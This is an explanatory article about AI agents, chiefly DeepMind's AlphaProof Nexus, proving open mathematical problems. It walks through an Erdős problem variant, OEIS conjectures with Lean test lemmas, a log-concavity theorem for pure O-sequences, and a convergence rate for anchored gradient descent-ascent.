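Problem 26 concerns a set *A* of positive integers whose reciprocals add up to infinity. Erdős asked whether there must be some *k* such that, after adding *k* to every element of *A*, the multiples of the resulting numbers include almost all integers, in the sense of density 1. Ruzsa found a simple counterexample. In the weaker variant, the question is whether some choice of *k* can bring the density as close to 1 as you like. DeepMind's file for this variant bears the name of the number theorist Gérald Tenenbaum.

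The agent proved that the answer is still no by constructing a set for which the multiples have upper density below 3/4, whatever *k* you choose.

The construction assigns a prime to each shift, starting with 29 for a shift of 1 and 31 for a shift of 2. By the Chinese Remainder Theorem, there are numbers that become divisible by 29 when you add 1 and by 31 when you add 2. The smallest is 463, since 464 = 29 × 16 and 465 = 31 × 15. Adding 29 × 31 = 899 repeatedly gives the rest, starting with 1,362. The agent's set consists of blocks of such numbers, equally spaced within each block, and each new block uses more primes and therefore covers more shifts. Each block ends when its reciprocals add up to between 0.1 and 0.2, so the total over infinitely many blocks is infinite, as the question requires.

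For a given *k*, the proof deals separately with three groups of elements:

- All sufficiently late blocks are tied to the *k*th prime. After the shift, every element in them is divisible by that prime, so their multiples make up at most 1/29 of the integers.
- The earliest blocks together have at most *k*/10 elements. Each is larger than *k* after the shift, so its multiples make up less than 1/*k* of the integers, and all of them together at most 1/10.
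- One block remains in between. Its reciprocals add up to at most 0.2, and the shift makes them smaller still.

The total is about 0.334, well below 3/4. You could make it as small as you like by starting with larger primes, ending the blocks sooner and tying each block to more shifts.

Tsoukalas and colleagues acknowledge that the treatment of the late blocks resembles Ruzsa's counterexample. For the original question, the early elements hardly matter, because the multiples of finitely many numbers greater than 1 cannot cover almost all integers. The agent's contribution was to limit the early elements too, with one bound that holds for every shift.

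## Forty-four conjectures about integer sequences

DeepMind's second large test used conjectures from a reference work on integer sequences. Most of them are remarks that contributors left under a sequence, unlike the Erdős problems, which a famous mathematician had thought worth posing.

Neil Sloane began collecting integer sequences in 1964. His collection became the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which now holds more than 390,000 sequences and gains about 10,000 a year, according to *Sequencelib* (Moreira and Stubbs, 2026), a project to translate the encyclopedia into Lean. Each entry has an identifier starting with A, a definition and the sequence's first terms, followed by comments, formulas, links and short programs added by contributors. A mathematician who runs into an unfamiliar list of numbers can type it in and see whether anyone has come across it before.

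Conjectures usually enter the OEIS as signed comments. Somebody notices a pattern in the terms, checks it as far as a computer can and writes it down. For example, one entry begins 0, 4, 81, 14651, 956875. The conjecture is that, counting from term 0, term *p* − 1 is divisible by *p*⁴ for every prime *p* from 3 on, except 7. Term 2 is 3⁴, for instance, and term 4 is 5⁴ × 1531. A contributor had checked the conjecture up to *p* = 499. On 29 January 2026 Moritz Firsching, who co-wrote the DeepMind paper, added a line below it saying that the conjecture is true and linking to a proof.

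Volunteer editors screen submissions to keep out ill-defined or contrived sequences. They don't test how hard a conjecture is, and nobody has to try to prove one before posting it.

### From 2,649 conjectures to 44

Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures from OEIS and had Gemini choose 500. They told it to look for conjectures that were non-trivial, mathematically interesting, not famous and good candidates for automated proof. An agent based on Gemini then translated them into Lean. Eight of the translations were incompatible with a newer version of Lean, so DeepMind ran the full-featured agent on the remaining 492. People reviewed the solutions for correct formalization and novelty, after which 44 remained. Adamczewski points out that DeepMind's public repository contains Lean proofs for only 38 of them.

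The 9% success rate isn't directly comparable to the 2.5% for the Erdős statements, because DeepMind attempted every Erdős problem that had a Lean version, while Gemini picked these conjectures partly because they looked provable. If the agent could prove none of the conjectures outside the chosen 500, the rate for all 2,649 would be 1.7%. The true figure is probably higher, since Gemini also excluded conjectures it classed as trivial. The manual review lowers the rate slightly, because it removed bad solutions from the 44 but left any faulty statements among the 492.

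Few people seem to have worked on these conjectures. Adamczewski used a language model to trace who had proposed them, and found 127 people. One of them, the number theorist Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures. For 47% of the conjectures, the OEIS entry has no links or references.

### Test lemmas

An AI translated the conjectures, so DeepMind needed some protection against bad translations. OEIS makes one kind of check easy, because every entry lists the first terms. Before attempting a conjecture, the agent had to prove a few test lemmas, which state that the Lean definition produces those terms. Here is a made-up file in this style for the sequence in the next part, which counts the nonempty subsets of {1, …, *n*} that have a whole-number average:

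```lean
def a (n : ℕ) : ℕ :=
  ((Finset.Icc 1 n).powerset.filter
    (fun S => S.Nonempty ∧ S.card ∣ ∑ x ∈ S, x)).card

theorem test_1 : a 1 = 1 := by sorry
theorem test_2 : a 2 = 2 := by sorry
theorem test_3 : a 3 = 5 := by sorry
```

The definition counts the nonempty subsets of {1, …, *n*} whose size divides the sum of their elements. If the translator had left out "nonempty", every count would be one too high, because the empty set has size 0 and sum 0, and 0 divides 0 in Lean. The first test lemma would then reduce to 2 = 1, which the agent could not prove. Starting the sequence at the wrong index would usually make a test lemma unprovable too.

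Proofs like these are often routine. Moreira and Stubbs automatically generated more than 1.6 million of them for over 25,000 sequences. The proofs are harder when a sequence's definition gives Lean no procedure for computing its terms.

Test lemmas that check a sequence's first terms miss a definition that goes wrong only in later terms. For example, the powers of 2 begin 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and so does the sequence for the most regions you can divide a circle into by joining points on it with straight lines. The next term is 32 for the powers of 2 and 31 for the regions.

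They also don't show whether the conjecture itself was translated correctly, and a translator can get it wrong even with a perfect definition. An example came up in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a thread that Adamczewski (2026) started on a mailing list for OEIS contributors. A model had "disproved" a conjecture that a certain term exists for every positive integer *n*. The Lean statement covered all natural numbers, and the model's counterexample was *n* = 0. Catching such an error requires a person to compare the Lean statement with the original, as it did for the first version of Erdős problem 125.

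### A051293: subsets with a whole-number average

Layman (1999), in *A051293*, contributed the sequence that the sample file defines. For *n* = 3, five subsets qualify:

{1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3}

The other two, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, average 1.5 and 2.5. The counts begin 1, 2, 5, 8, 15, 26 and reach 111,164 at *n* = 20.

Benoit Cloitre conjectured a formula for how the count *a*(*n*) grows:

$$a(n)=\frac{2^{n+1}}{n}\left(c_0+\frac{c_1}{n}+\frac{c_2}{n^2}+\cdots+\frac{c_5}{n^5}+o(n^{-5})\right).$$

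The last term stands for an error that becomes negligible compared with 1/*n*⁵ as *n* grows. The numerators *c*<sub>0</sub> to *c*<sub>5</sub> are 1, 1, 3, 13, 75 and 541, where *c*<sub>*k*</sub> is the number of ways to rank *k* competitors if ties are allowed.

Cloitre signed his comment on 20 October 2002, so this conjecture had been in OEIS for 23 years. Tsoukalas and colleagues date it to 2002 in one place and 2022 in another, and a table that a language model wrote for Adamczewski's paper gives 2003.

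The proof starts from a reasonable guess. A set of *k* numbers has a whole-number average if *k* divides their sum. The sum can leave *k* different remainders, so about one in *k* of the *k*-element subsets should qualify. Adding this up over all sizes gives

$$M(n)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{k}\binom{n}{k}=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{2^j-1}{j}.$$

For *n* = 3, the guess is 3 + 3/2 + 1/3, or about 4.83, and the true count is 5. For *n* = 20, the guess is about 111,139, which is only 25 too low.

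The agent then had to show that the guess is never far off. It used a standard method to express the unevenness of the remainders in terms of products of *n* factors of the form 1 + *z*ω<sup>*m*</sup>, for *m* from 1 to *n*, where *z* and ω are complex numbers of size 1. Each factor can have size up to 2, which bounds the product only by 2<sup>*n*</sup>. That is the total number of subsets, so it is useless as an error bound.

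But the powers of ω repeat in a cycle, and the factors in a full cycle partly cancel. In the shortest cycle, ω is −1, and two neighboring factors multiply to (1 + *z*)(1 − *z*) = 1 − *z*², which has size at most 2, whereas two separate factors might have given 4. Longer cycles cancel even more. The whole product is therefore at most about 2<sup>*n*/2</sup>, and the agent bounds the total error over all subset sizes by 2*n* × 2<sup>*n*/2</sup>.

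Each time *n* goes up by 2, the main term roughly quadruples while this bound only about doubles. At *n* = 100, the main term has 29 digits, the smallest correction in Cloitre's formula (the one with 541) has 22, and the error has at most 18.

What remains is to get Cloitre's numbers out of *M*(*n*). The −1 in each numerator makes hardly any difference, so take the sum of 2<sup>*j*</sup>/*j* and read it backwards. The last term is 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n*, the one before it is about half as large, and so on, for a total of about 2 × 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n*. The term *i* places from the end is slightly larger than repeated halving suggests, because its denominator is *n* − *i*:

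$$\frac{2^{n-i}}{n-i}=\frac{2^n}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{2^i}\left(1+\frac{i}{n}+\frac{i^2}{n^2}+\cdots\right).$$

The sum of *i*/2<sup>*i*</sup> over all positive integers *i* is 2. Replacing the numerator with *i*², *i*³, *i*⁴ and *i*⁵ gives 6, 26, 150 and 1,082. Halving the five sums gives 1, 3, 13, 75 and 541.

This last step comes from a second proof, which one of Anthropic's Claude models produced for $33 as part of Adamczewski's study. DeepMind's agent took Cloitre's formula as given and checked that it grows by almost exactly 2<sup>*n*</sup>/*n* from *n* − 1 to *n*, and that the small discrepancies are too small in total to matter. The agent's proof is valid but doesn't show where 541 comes from.

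The backwards sum also gives as many further coefficients as you like. Cloitre had conjectured that the pattern continues for any number of terms, but DeepMind's Lean statement covers only the six he wrote out. His general version is false as typed because he didn't multiply the error term by 2<sup>*n*+1</sup>/*n*, though his meaning is clear.

Tsoukalas and colleagues comment that a good part of the work lay in finding the formula to conjecture, which seems right. The OEIS entry has an exact formula for *a*(*n*), in which the main part is the sum of 2<sup>*k*</sup>/*k* and the other terms grow only about as fast as 2<sup>*k*/3</sup>. A proof that started from it could have skipped the estimate with complex numbers, but a Lean proof would have had to establish the formula first.

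### A228143: an eighth root

The other conjecture that DeepMind wrote up in full, from OEIS's *A228143*, starts with the Apéry numbers 1, 5, 73, 1,445, …, which Roger Apéry used in a famous proof about irrational numbers. Arranging them in larger and larger square grids and taking determinants gives 1, 48, 161,856, …, where 48 is 1 × 73 − 5 × 5. These are the coefficients of the power series *A*(*x*) = 1 + 48*x* + 161,856*x*² + …. In April 2018 Peter Bala conjectured that if you replace *x* by *x*/3 and take the eighth root, all the coefficients are whole numbers. The result begins 1 + 2*x* + 2,234*x*², and he had checked it up to *x*³⁰. The agent proved that the coefficient of *x*<sup>*n*</sup> in *A*(*x*) is divisible by 16 × 3<sup>*n*</sup> for every *n* from 1 on. After the replacement, every coefficient except the first is therefore a multiple of 16, and such a series always has an eighth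 root with whole-number coefficients, because you can solve for them one at a time. Zhu and Sun (2016) had already proved, in *Hankel-Type Determinants for Some Combinatorial Sequences*, that 24<sup>*n*</sup> divides the same coefficient. That implies the agent's divisibility result for every *n* from 2 on, and for *n* = 1 the coefficient is 48 itself, so only the short step about eighth roots was missing. Tsoukalas and colleagues do not cite that paper.

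### OEIS Open: the same conjectures with a simpler agent

In August 2026 Adamczewski, of the research organization Epoch AI, published a study in which general-purpose language models attempted the same 492 Lean statements. His agent is a single model in a loop with three tools: a command line, a text editor and a readout of the remaining time and money. The model can use Lean, Mathlib, Python and the algebra system SageMath, but not the internet. The agent has no shared pool of sketches, no rater and no AlphaProof. As in DeepMind's runs, either a proof or a disproof counts. An attempt ends when the model settles the conjecture, uses up its budget or reaches 72 hours of working time.

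With one attempt per conjecture and a limit of $50, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 of the 492, or 30%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%, while AlphaProof Nexus had settled 9%. The three models cost an average of $6 to $10 per solved conjecture. DeepMind's researchers told Adamczewski that the average for AlphaProof Nexus had been roughly $10, with about $50 for the hardest few.

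Adamczewski also drew a random sample of 100 conjectures and raised the spending limit to $200 per conjecture. Gemini 3.5 Flash then settled 29%, GPT-5.6 Sol 43% and Claude Fable 5 44%. Spending ten times as much added about ten percentage points, with no sign of leveling off. He estimates that the best of these models would settle about 216 of the 492 conjectures at that limit.

Two attempts to improve the agent made no difference. One gave the models an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. The other added subagents, a memory and a to-do list.

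Some of the solutions came from computer searches and include a certificate that verifies the result. Sun conjectured that only 1, 4 and 6 can be written in exactly one way as the number of primes up to *k*(*k* + 1) plus the number of primes up to *m*(*m* + 1)/2. A model found a counterexample, 51,156, and proved in Lean that *k* = 16 and *m* = 1,119 is the only pair that gives this number.

Others involve much deeper mathematics than either of DeepMind's two worked examples. One conjecture gives an upper bound for the sum of the remainders that 1², 2², …, *n*² leave when divided by *n*. For *n* = 7 the remainders are 1, 4, 2, 2, 4, 1 and 0, which add up to 14. The negatives of these squares leave 6, 3, 5, 5, 3, 6 and 0, which add up to 28. The model proved that, for every *n*, the total for the squares is never larger than the total for their negatives, and the bound follows easily. The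 proof uses Gauss sums and Dirichlet L-series, standard tools of analytic number theory, and the run that produced it cost $86.

### What the study implies about the 44

The gap between 147 and 44 is somewhat smaller than it looks. People had reviewed DeepMind's 44 for faulty statements and novelty, while Adamczewski took the Lean statements as they were and counted everything the checker accepted. Within hours of his post to the mailing list, Antti Karttunen reported that the claimed disproof for sequence A379240 was wrong because the AI had confused two other sequences. That result had cost less than $1, and the one that used *n* = 0 had cost about $1. Adamczewski advised treating anything settled for under $5 with suspicion. Even if a third of the 147 turned out to be worthless, the remaining 98 would be more than twice DeepMind's number.

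Adamczewski's study shows that results like the 44 don't require DeepMind's elaborate search. DeepMind's own simple agent, which later proved all nine Erdős statements again, supports this. The comparison doesn't show that the simple design is better, though Adamczewski leans toward that view. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 came out two to three months after the Gemini model that AlphaProof Nexus used, and he reports no run with that older model. His agents could also search for counterexamples in Python and SageMath, while DeepMind's provers could only edit a Lean file and call AlphaProof.

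The 44 are also a poor measure of how many of these conjectures AI could settle in 2026. By late August, the runs in Adamczewski's experiments had together settled 160 of the 492, counting those with faulty statements. Adamczewski and Bloom also tested models on harder problems, 68 open Erdős problems that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in the OEIS study, solved only 3% of them with a budget of $300 per problem.

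## The algebraic geometry question about pure O-sequences

Besides the two large collections, DeepMind tried the agent on smaller sets of problems from particular fields. One set had eight problems in algebraic geometry, the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations. Some were textbook-style exercises and four were open problems, two of which the agent solved. The preprint describes only one of these two, a question about lists of numbers called pure O-sequences. Neither stating the question nor proving the answer requires any geometry.

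### Counting divisors

Take the monomials *x*²*y* and *z*³, which both have degree 3. Now list everything that divides at least one of them, and sort the list by degree:

| Degree | Divisors | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | *x*, *y*, *z* | 3 |
| 2 | *x*², *xy*, *z*² | 3 |
| 3 | *x*²*y*, *z*³ | 2 |

The last column, 1, 3, 3, 2, is a pure O-sequence. Any finite set of monomials of equal degree gives one in the same way. The codimension is the number of variables and the type is the number of top monomials, so this sequence has codimension 3 and type 2.

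A sequence *h*<sub>0</sub>, *h*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub>, … is log-concave if each term squared is at least the product of its two neighbors:

$$h_i^2\ \ge\ h_{i-1}\,h_{i+1}.$$

The example satisfies the condition, since 3² ≥ 1 × 3 and 3² ≥ 3 × 2. For positive numbers, the condition means that the ratio of each term to the one before never increases. Here the ratios are 3, 1 and 2/3. A log-concave sequence is therefore unimodal, meaning that once it starts to fall, it never rises again.

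The agent proved that every pure O-sequence of codimension 3 and type 2 is log-concave.

### Stanley's level algebras

Richard Stanley introduced these sequences in the late 1970s, in work on algebra. If we start with all polynomials in *x*, *y* and *z* and set every monomial outside the table to zero, so that *yz* = 0 and *x*³ = 0, for example, we get a small algebra. Its Hilbert function gives the number of independent elements in each degree, which is again 1, 3, 3, 2. Stanley called such an algebra level if the elements that become zero when multiplied by any variable all lie in the top degree. This condition is why the top monomials must have equal degree.

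Level algebras can come from any polynomials whose terms all have the same degree. You count independent partial derivatives instead of the divisors counted in the table. For *x*²*y* the two counts agree, because the first derivatives are 2*xy* and *x*², the second derivatives are multiples of *x* and *y*, and the third derivatives are constants. Pure O-sequences come from the special case where every starting polynomial is a monomial.

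### Where log-concavity fails

Zanello (2022), in *Log-concavity of level Hilbert functions and pure O-sequences*, worked out which combinations of codimension and type guarantee log-concavity. A pure O-sequence with one top monomial is always log-concave. Each divisor of *x*<sup>*a*</sup>*y*<sup>*b*</sup>*z*<sup>*c*</sup> is an independent choice of three exponents, so the sequence lists the coefficients of 1 + *q* + … + *q*<sup>*a*</sup> multiplied by the same kind of polynomial for *b* and *c*, and such products are log-concave. Iarrobino (2022) had shown a few months earlier, in *Log-concave Gorenstein sequences*, that sequences in two variables are also log-concave, whatever the type.

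With three variables and four top monomials, it can fail. One of Zanello's examples is *x*⁴*y*⁴*z*⁴, *x*¹⁰*yz*, *xy*¹⁰*z* and *xyz*¹⁰, all of degree 12. These are their numbers of divisors in three consecutive degrees:

| | Degree 8 | Degree 9 | Degree 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*⁴*y*⁴*z*⁴ | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| Each of the other three | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 27 | 22 | 18 |

The four monomials have no common divisors in these degrees, so their counts can be added. The square of the middle total is 484 and the product of its neighbors is 486, so the condition fails. If you drop one of the three long monomials, the totals become 23, 18 and 14, and the condition holds by the same margin, 324 against 322.

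With a fourth variable *t*, two monomials are enough. Together, *x*¹⁴*y*¹⁴*z*¹⁴ and *x*³⁰*y*⁴*z*⁴*t*⁴ have 245, 230 and 216 divisors in degrees 28, 29 and 30, and 230² = 52,900 is less than 245 × 216 = 52,920.

This was the position before DeepMind's result:

| Variables | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Type 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | always | always | always | always |
| 3 | always | **open** | open | can fail |
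| 4 or more | always | can fail | can fail | can fail |

Zanello singled out codimension 3 and type 2 as perhaps the main remaining case, and it was the only one he could not settle for level algebras in general. Type 3 and many larger types were also open, although Tsoukalas and colleagues in their supplement present type 2 as the only remaining case.

### How old the question was

Tsoukalas and colleagues call this a well-known question that had been open for about fifteen years. Their supplement says "over a decade" and cites Zanello's paper and an earlier monograph he co-authored. In that monograph, *On the shape of a pure O-sequence*, Boij, Migliore, Miró-Roig and colleagues (2010) proved that sequences of codimension 3 and type 2 are unimodal, and the fifteen years probably run from that result. But the monograph's further questions about which types behave well concern unimodality,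 which is a weaker property.

The question about log-concavity seems to date from 2022. Zanello posed it explicitly in October of that year, and he writes that the property had received little attention in this field before Iarrobino's preprint in July. By that count, the question was less than four years old when the agent answered it.

### One monomial plus a shifted copy

The proof starts by separating the two top monomials. In the first example, *x*²*y* alone gives 1, 2, 2, 1. The divisors of *z*³ not yet counted are *z*, *z*² and *z*³, which give 0, 1, 1, 1. Dividing these three by *z* leaves 1, *z* and *z*², the divisors of *z*², so the second sequence is that of a smaller monomial, shifted by one degree.

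This works for any two monomials of equal degree in three variables. Since their exponents have the same sum, one of the two must have the larger exponent in exactly one variable. For instance, *x*⁸*y*²*z*² has a larger exponent than *x*⁴*y*⁴*z*⁴ only in *x*. A divisor of *x*⁸*y*²*z*² is therefore new exactly when it contains at least *x*⁵, and dividing all the new ones by *x*⁵ leaves the divisors of *x*³*y*²*z*². The full sequence is:

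| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*⁴*y*⁴*z*⁴ | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 18 | 19 | 18 | 15 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Shifted copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 22 | 24 | 23 | 18 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

This step can already fail with four variables. In Zanello's pair, *x*¹⁴*y*¹⁴*z*¹⁴ has the larger exponents in *y* and *z*, and *x*³⁰*y*⁴*z*⁴*t*⁴ has the larger exponents in *x* and *t*, so neither monomial has the larger exponent in just one variable.

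### Second differences

Next, the agent rewrote the condition itself. Take three consecutive terms and call the first one *p*. Let *s* be the step from the first term to the second, and let *k* be the amount by which the next step is larger than *s*. The terms are then *p*, *p* + *s* and *p* + 2*s* + *k*, and

$$(p+s)^2-p\,(p+2s+k)=s^2-kp.$$

Log-concavity means that *s*² ≥ *kp* for every three consecutive terms, where *p* is the first term, *s* is the step from the first term to the second, and *k* is the second difference, or the second step minus the first. The inequality always holds when *k* is zero or negative. It fails for 27, 22, 18, because the steps are −5 and −4, so *k* is 1, *s*² is 25 and *kp* is 27.

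In the row for *x*⁴*y*⁴*z*⁴, the steps are 2, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, −1, −3, −5, −4, −3, −2. They go up by 1 at a time near the start, then down by 2 at a time, then up by 1 again near the end. For every monomial in three variables, *k* is never more than 1, and it equals 1 only near the two ends. Near the start, every monomial of the given degree is a divisor, which produces the triangular numbers 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. The end mirrors the start because each divisor pairs with the quotient you get when you divide the top monomial by it.

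The total has two parts, the first monomial's sequence and the shifted copy, so its second difference is at most 2. The agent's proof splits into five cases according to which part contributes a 1 and at which end.

### When both parts contribute

If *k* = 2, each part contributes 1, so each must be near one of its ends. The proof first shows that both must be near their final ends.

Let *a* and *b* be the exponents of *x* and *y* in the first monomial, where *x* is the variable whose exponent is larger in the other monomial than in the first. The shifted copy begins in degree *a* + 1. The first monomial is near its start at most up to degree *a*, where the copy is zero and can't contribute. So the first monomial must be near its end, which requires the last of the three degrees to be at least *a* + *b* + 2. If the copy were still near its start, that degree would be at most *a* + *b* + 1,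 because the exponent of *y* in the smaller monomial is at most *b*. This is a contradiction, so the copy is near its end too.

The two parts end in the same degree, and near the end both follow the triangular numbers in reverse. Suppose the first of the three terms lies *j* degrees below the top. Each part then contributes

$$\frac{(j+1)(j+2)}{2},\qquad \frac{j(j+1)}{2},\qquad \frac{(j-1)j}{2},$$

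and the totals are twice these numbers. Log-concavity requires

$$j^2(j+1)^2\ \ge\ (j+1)(j+2)\cdot(j-1)j.$$

Dividing both sides by *j*(*j* + 1) leaves *j*² + *j* ≥ *j*² + *j* − 2, which is true. This case occurs in the last three columns of the table of thirteen degrees, where *j* = 2 and the totals are 12, 6 and 2. The square of the middle total is 6² = 36, which is at least 12 × 2 = 24.

### When one part contributes

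Now suppose that *k* = 1 because one part is near its final end and the other contributes 0. With *j* as before, the first part has (*j* + 1)(*j* + 2)/2 divisors in the first of the three degrees and *j* + 1 fewer in the middle degree. The other part is no longer rising, so its count falls by some *u* ≥ 0 between those degrees. It has at most *j*(*j* + 1)/2 divisors in the middle degree, because in the mirror image there are only that many monomials of the relevant degree. It therefore has at most *j*(*j* + 1)/2 + *u* in the first degree.

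Two consecutive triangular numbers always add up to a square (6 + 10 = 16, for example), so

$$p\ \le\ \frac{(j+1)(j+2)}{2}+\frac{j(j+1)}{2}+u=(j+1)^2+u.$$

The step for the total is −(*j* + 1 + *u*), and its square is at least (*j* + 1)² + *u*. That proves *s*² ≥ *p*. The calculation is the same whichever of the two parts is near its end, so it covers two of the five cases.

It also explains Zanello's counterexample with four monomials. In that example, *j* is 4, so a single extra part could have at most 10 divisors in the middle degree, but the three long monomials together have 12.

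In the last two cases, one part is near its start. If that part is the first monomial, the copy hasn't begun, so the totals are the triangular numbers. If it is the copy, the first monomial's count grows by *a* + 1 with each degree, and another short calculation gives the result.

### What was new

Those last two cases concern only the first half of the sequence, where the result was already known. Zanello had pointed out that, for every pure O-sequence in three variables, log-concavity up to the midpoint follows easily from Iarrobino's argument. The agent proved it again, and the case with the copy near its start is the longest in the published proof. The new part of the theorem is the second half, where the sequence decreases, and the three short calculations about its end are enough to prove that part.

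Tsoukalas and colleagues call the argument substantial and the reformulation nontrivial. The write-up is several pages long and mistakes are easy to make in the case analysis, so a Lean check is useful. But the ideas are elementary: a count of what two monomials have in common, second differences and triangular numbers. Zanello had, by his own account, spent at least a decade on these sequences and the related algebra, and he still listed the question as open, so the answer can't have been obvious. As with several of the Erdős problems, though, there is little sign that many people had looked for it.

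The theorem gives a second proof that these sequences are unimodal. Boij and colleagues had derived this from a structural result, that the algebras have the weak Lefschetz property, while the new proof only counts divisors. Zanello had expected a positive answer to provide such a proof.

The proof doesn't settle type 3 in three variables, or type 2 for level algebras that start from general polynomials, where even unimodality was unknown when Zanello wrote. General polynomials are harder to control because they can have more independent derivatives than a monomial has divisors. Zanello's counterexample for three polynomials in three variables contains the same numbers as the one above, 27, 22 and 18. Two of its polynomials contribute 6 each in each of these degrees, for a total of 12, while the counterexample above needed three monomials to add 12. The agent's first step, sorting the divisors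 of one monomial by whether they also divide the other, has no obvious counterpart for derivatives.

Nobody seems to have used the theorem in later work so far.

### Gergely Bérczi and the choice of problems

Gergely Bérczi, an associate professor at Aarhus University, was the first research mathematician to use AlphaProof Nexus. He looked for suitable problems, helped to write up the proofs, and was one of the five authors who validated the agent's solutions. Tsoukalas and colleagues don't say who chose the eight problems in algebraic geometry, but it was most likely Bérczi, since that is his field.

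The choice of problem matters in algebraic geometry because Lean's library covers the field much less fully than number theory or combinatorics. The question about pure O-sequences largely avoids this difficulty because the published proof represents a monomial such as *x*²*y* as a list of exponents, (2, 1, 0), and needs only finite sets of such lists and some arithmetic. An expert who knows the literature and the system's limits can pick out questions like this, so two successes out of four don't show how the agent would do on open problems in algebraic geometry generally. The preprint also doesn't list the other seven problems, so outsiders can't judge how hard they were.

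Bérczi has also worked with AI systems that write in prose. According to Aarhus University, he was an early tester of AI Co-Mathematician, another Google DeepMind system, and used it to study a different family of numbers that also had log-concavity conjectures. He helped Johannes Schmitt's group in Zurich develop ProofCouncil, which solved six of the ten problems in the second round of First Proof, more than the other three AI systems that took part each solved.

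## A faster proven convergence rate in optimization

DeepMind's optimization result is about how quickly a known algorithm for min-max problems approaches a solution. In these problems, *x* is chosen to make a function *L*(*x*, *y*) as small as possible, and *y* to make it as large as possible. A two-player game has this form if one player's gain is the other's loss. A solution is a saddle point, where changing *x* alone can't lower *L* and changing *y* alone can't raise it.

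### Why the plain method fails

The obvious method, gradient descent-ascent, repeatedly moves *x* a little downhill and *y* a little uphill. It fails even on *L*(*x*, *y*) = *xy*, which has its saddle point at (0, 0). The slope in the *x* direction is *y* and the slope in the *y* direction is *x*, so with a step size of 0.1 the method is

$$x_{t+1}=x_t-0.1\,y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+0.1\,x_t.$$

If you square both and add them, the cross terms cancel and leave 1.01(*x*<sub>*t*</sub>² + *y*<sub>*t*</sub>²). The point spirals away from the solution, and its squared distance grows by 1% per step, reaching about 21,000 times its initial value after 1,000 steps. A smaller step only slows this down, since a step of size α multiplies the squared distance by 1 + α².

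### Pulling back toward the start

Ryu, Yuan and Yin (2019), in *ODE Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Optimism and Anchoring*, proposed adding a pull toward the starting point, which they called anchoring. Write *z* for the pair (*x*, *y*) and *G*(*z*) for the slope in *x* together with minus the slope in *y*. Each step then changes *z* by

$$z_{t+1}-z_t=\beta_t\,(z_0-z_t)-\alpha_t\,G(z_t).$$

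Here α<sub>*t*</sub> is the step size and β<sub>*t*</sub> is the strength of the pull.

An anchored step pulls toward the starting point, which is usually not the solution. Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method* that this is the same as taking a plain step on a slightly different problem, with an added penalty for distance from the start. The penalty gives that problem the curvature that *xy* lacks. As the penalty fades, the solution of the modified problem moves to the solution of the original.

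The next table shows the squared distance from the solution for *xy*, starting at (1, 0). Both columns use the step sizes that DeepMind's agent later found, but only the right column includes the pull.

| Step | Without the pull | With the pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 51 | about 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 5,001 | about 0.0004 |

### The old and new guarantees

Both guarantees bound the squared length of *G*(*z*<sub>*t*</sub>), which is zero exactly at a saddle point. They apply to the point the method reaches after *t* steps, not just to an average of all the points so far, which can converge while the points themselves keep circling.

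The assumptions are the same too. The function *L* must be convex in *x* (bowl-shaped or flat), concave in *y* (the reverse), and have a saddle point. There must also be a constant *K* such that moving a distance *r* changes *G* by at most *Kr*. Training neural networks is one of the main reasons for studying these methods, but it generally doesn't satisfy the convexity assumption.

Ryu and colleagues used the settings

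$$\alpha_t=\frac{1-p}{(t+1)^p},\qquad \beta_t=\frac{(1-p)\,\gamma}{t+1},$$

with γ at least 2 and *p* strictly between 1/2 and 1. They proved that the squared length of *G* is at most a constant divided by *t*<sup>2−2*p*</sup>. The exponent gets closer to 1 as *p* gets closer to 1/2, but it never reaches 1. DeepMind's agent proved a bound of a constant divided by *t*. The team published this in April, before it had described AlphaProof Nexus, as Surina, Suggala and colleagues (2026), in *An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent*.

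Here are the two bounds with the constants left out:

| Bound | *t* = 100 | *t* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old, *p* = 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Old, *p* = 0.6 | 0.025 | 0.00063 |
| Old, *p* = 0.51 | 0.011 | 0.00012 |
| New | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

When *p* is close to 1/2, the improvement is tiny. But the constant in the old bound may depend on *p*, so you can't get the new bound by letting *p* decrease to 1/2.

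The constant in the new bound is also very large, about 35,000 times *K*² times the squared distance between the start and the solution when γ = 2. In units of *K*² times that squared distance, the squared length of *G* is at most 1 at the start, while the bound is about 350 at *t* = 100 and 3.5 at *t* = 10,000. The theorem guarantees no improvement on the starting point until about 35,000 steps. The method does much better than this on *xy*, where the squared length of *G* is roughly 4/*t*. That example also shows that, with these settings, a better proof could improve the constant but not the 1/*t* rate.

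### Why *p* = 1/2 is the borderline

Ryu and colleagues started from an idealized version of the method with infinitely small steps, which a differential equation describes. In that version, the squared length of *G* falls like 1/τ² after time τ. For the real algorithm, τ is the sum of the step sizes, which is about *t*<sup>1−*p*</sup> after *t* steps. Substituting this for τ gives the old bound, 1/*t*<sup>2−2*p*</sup>.

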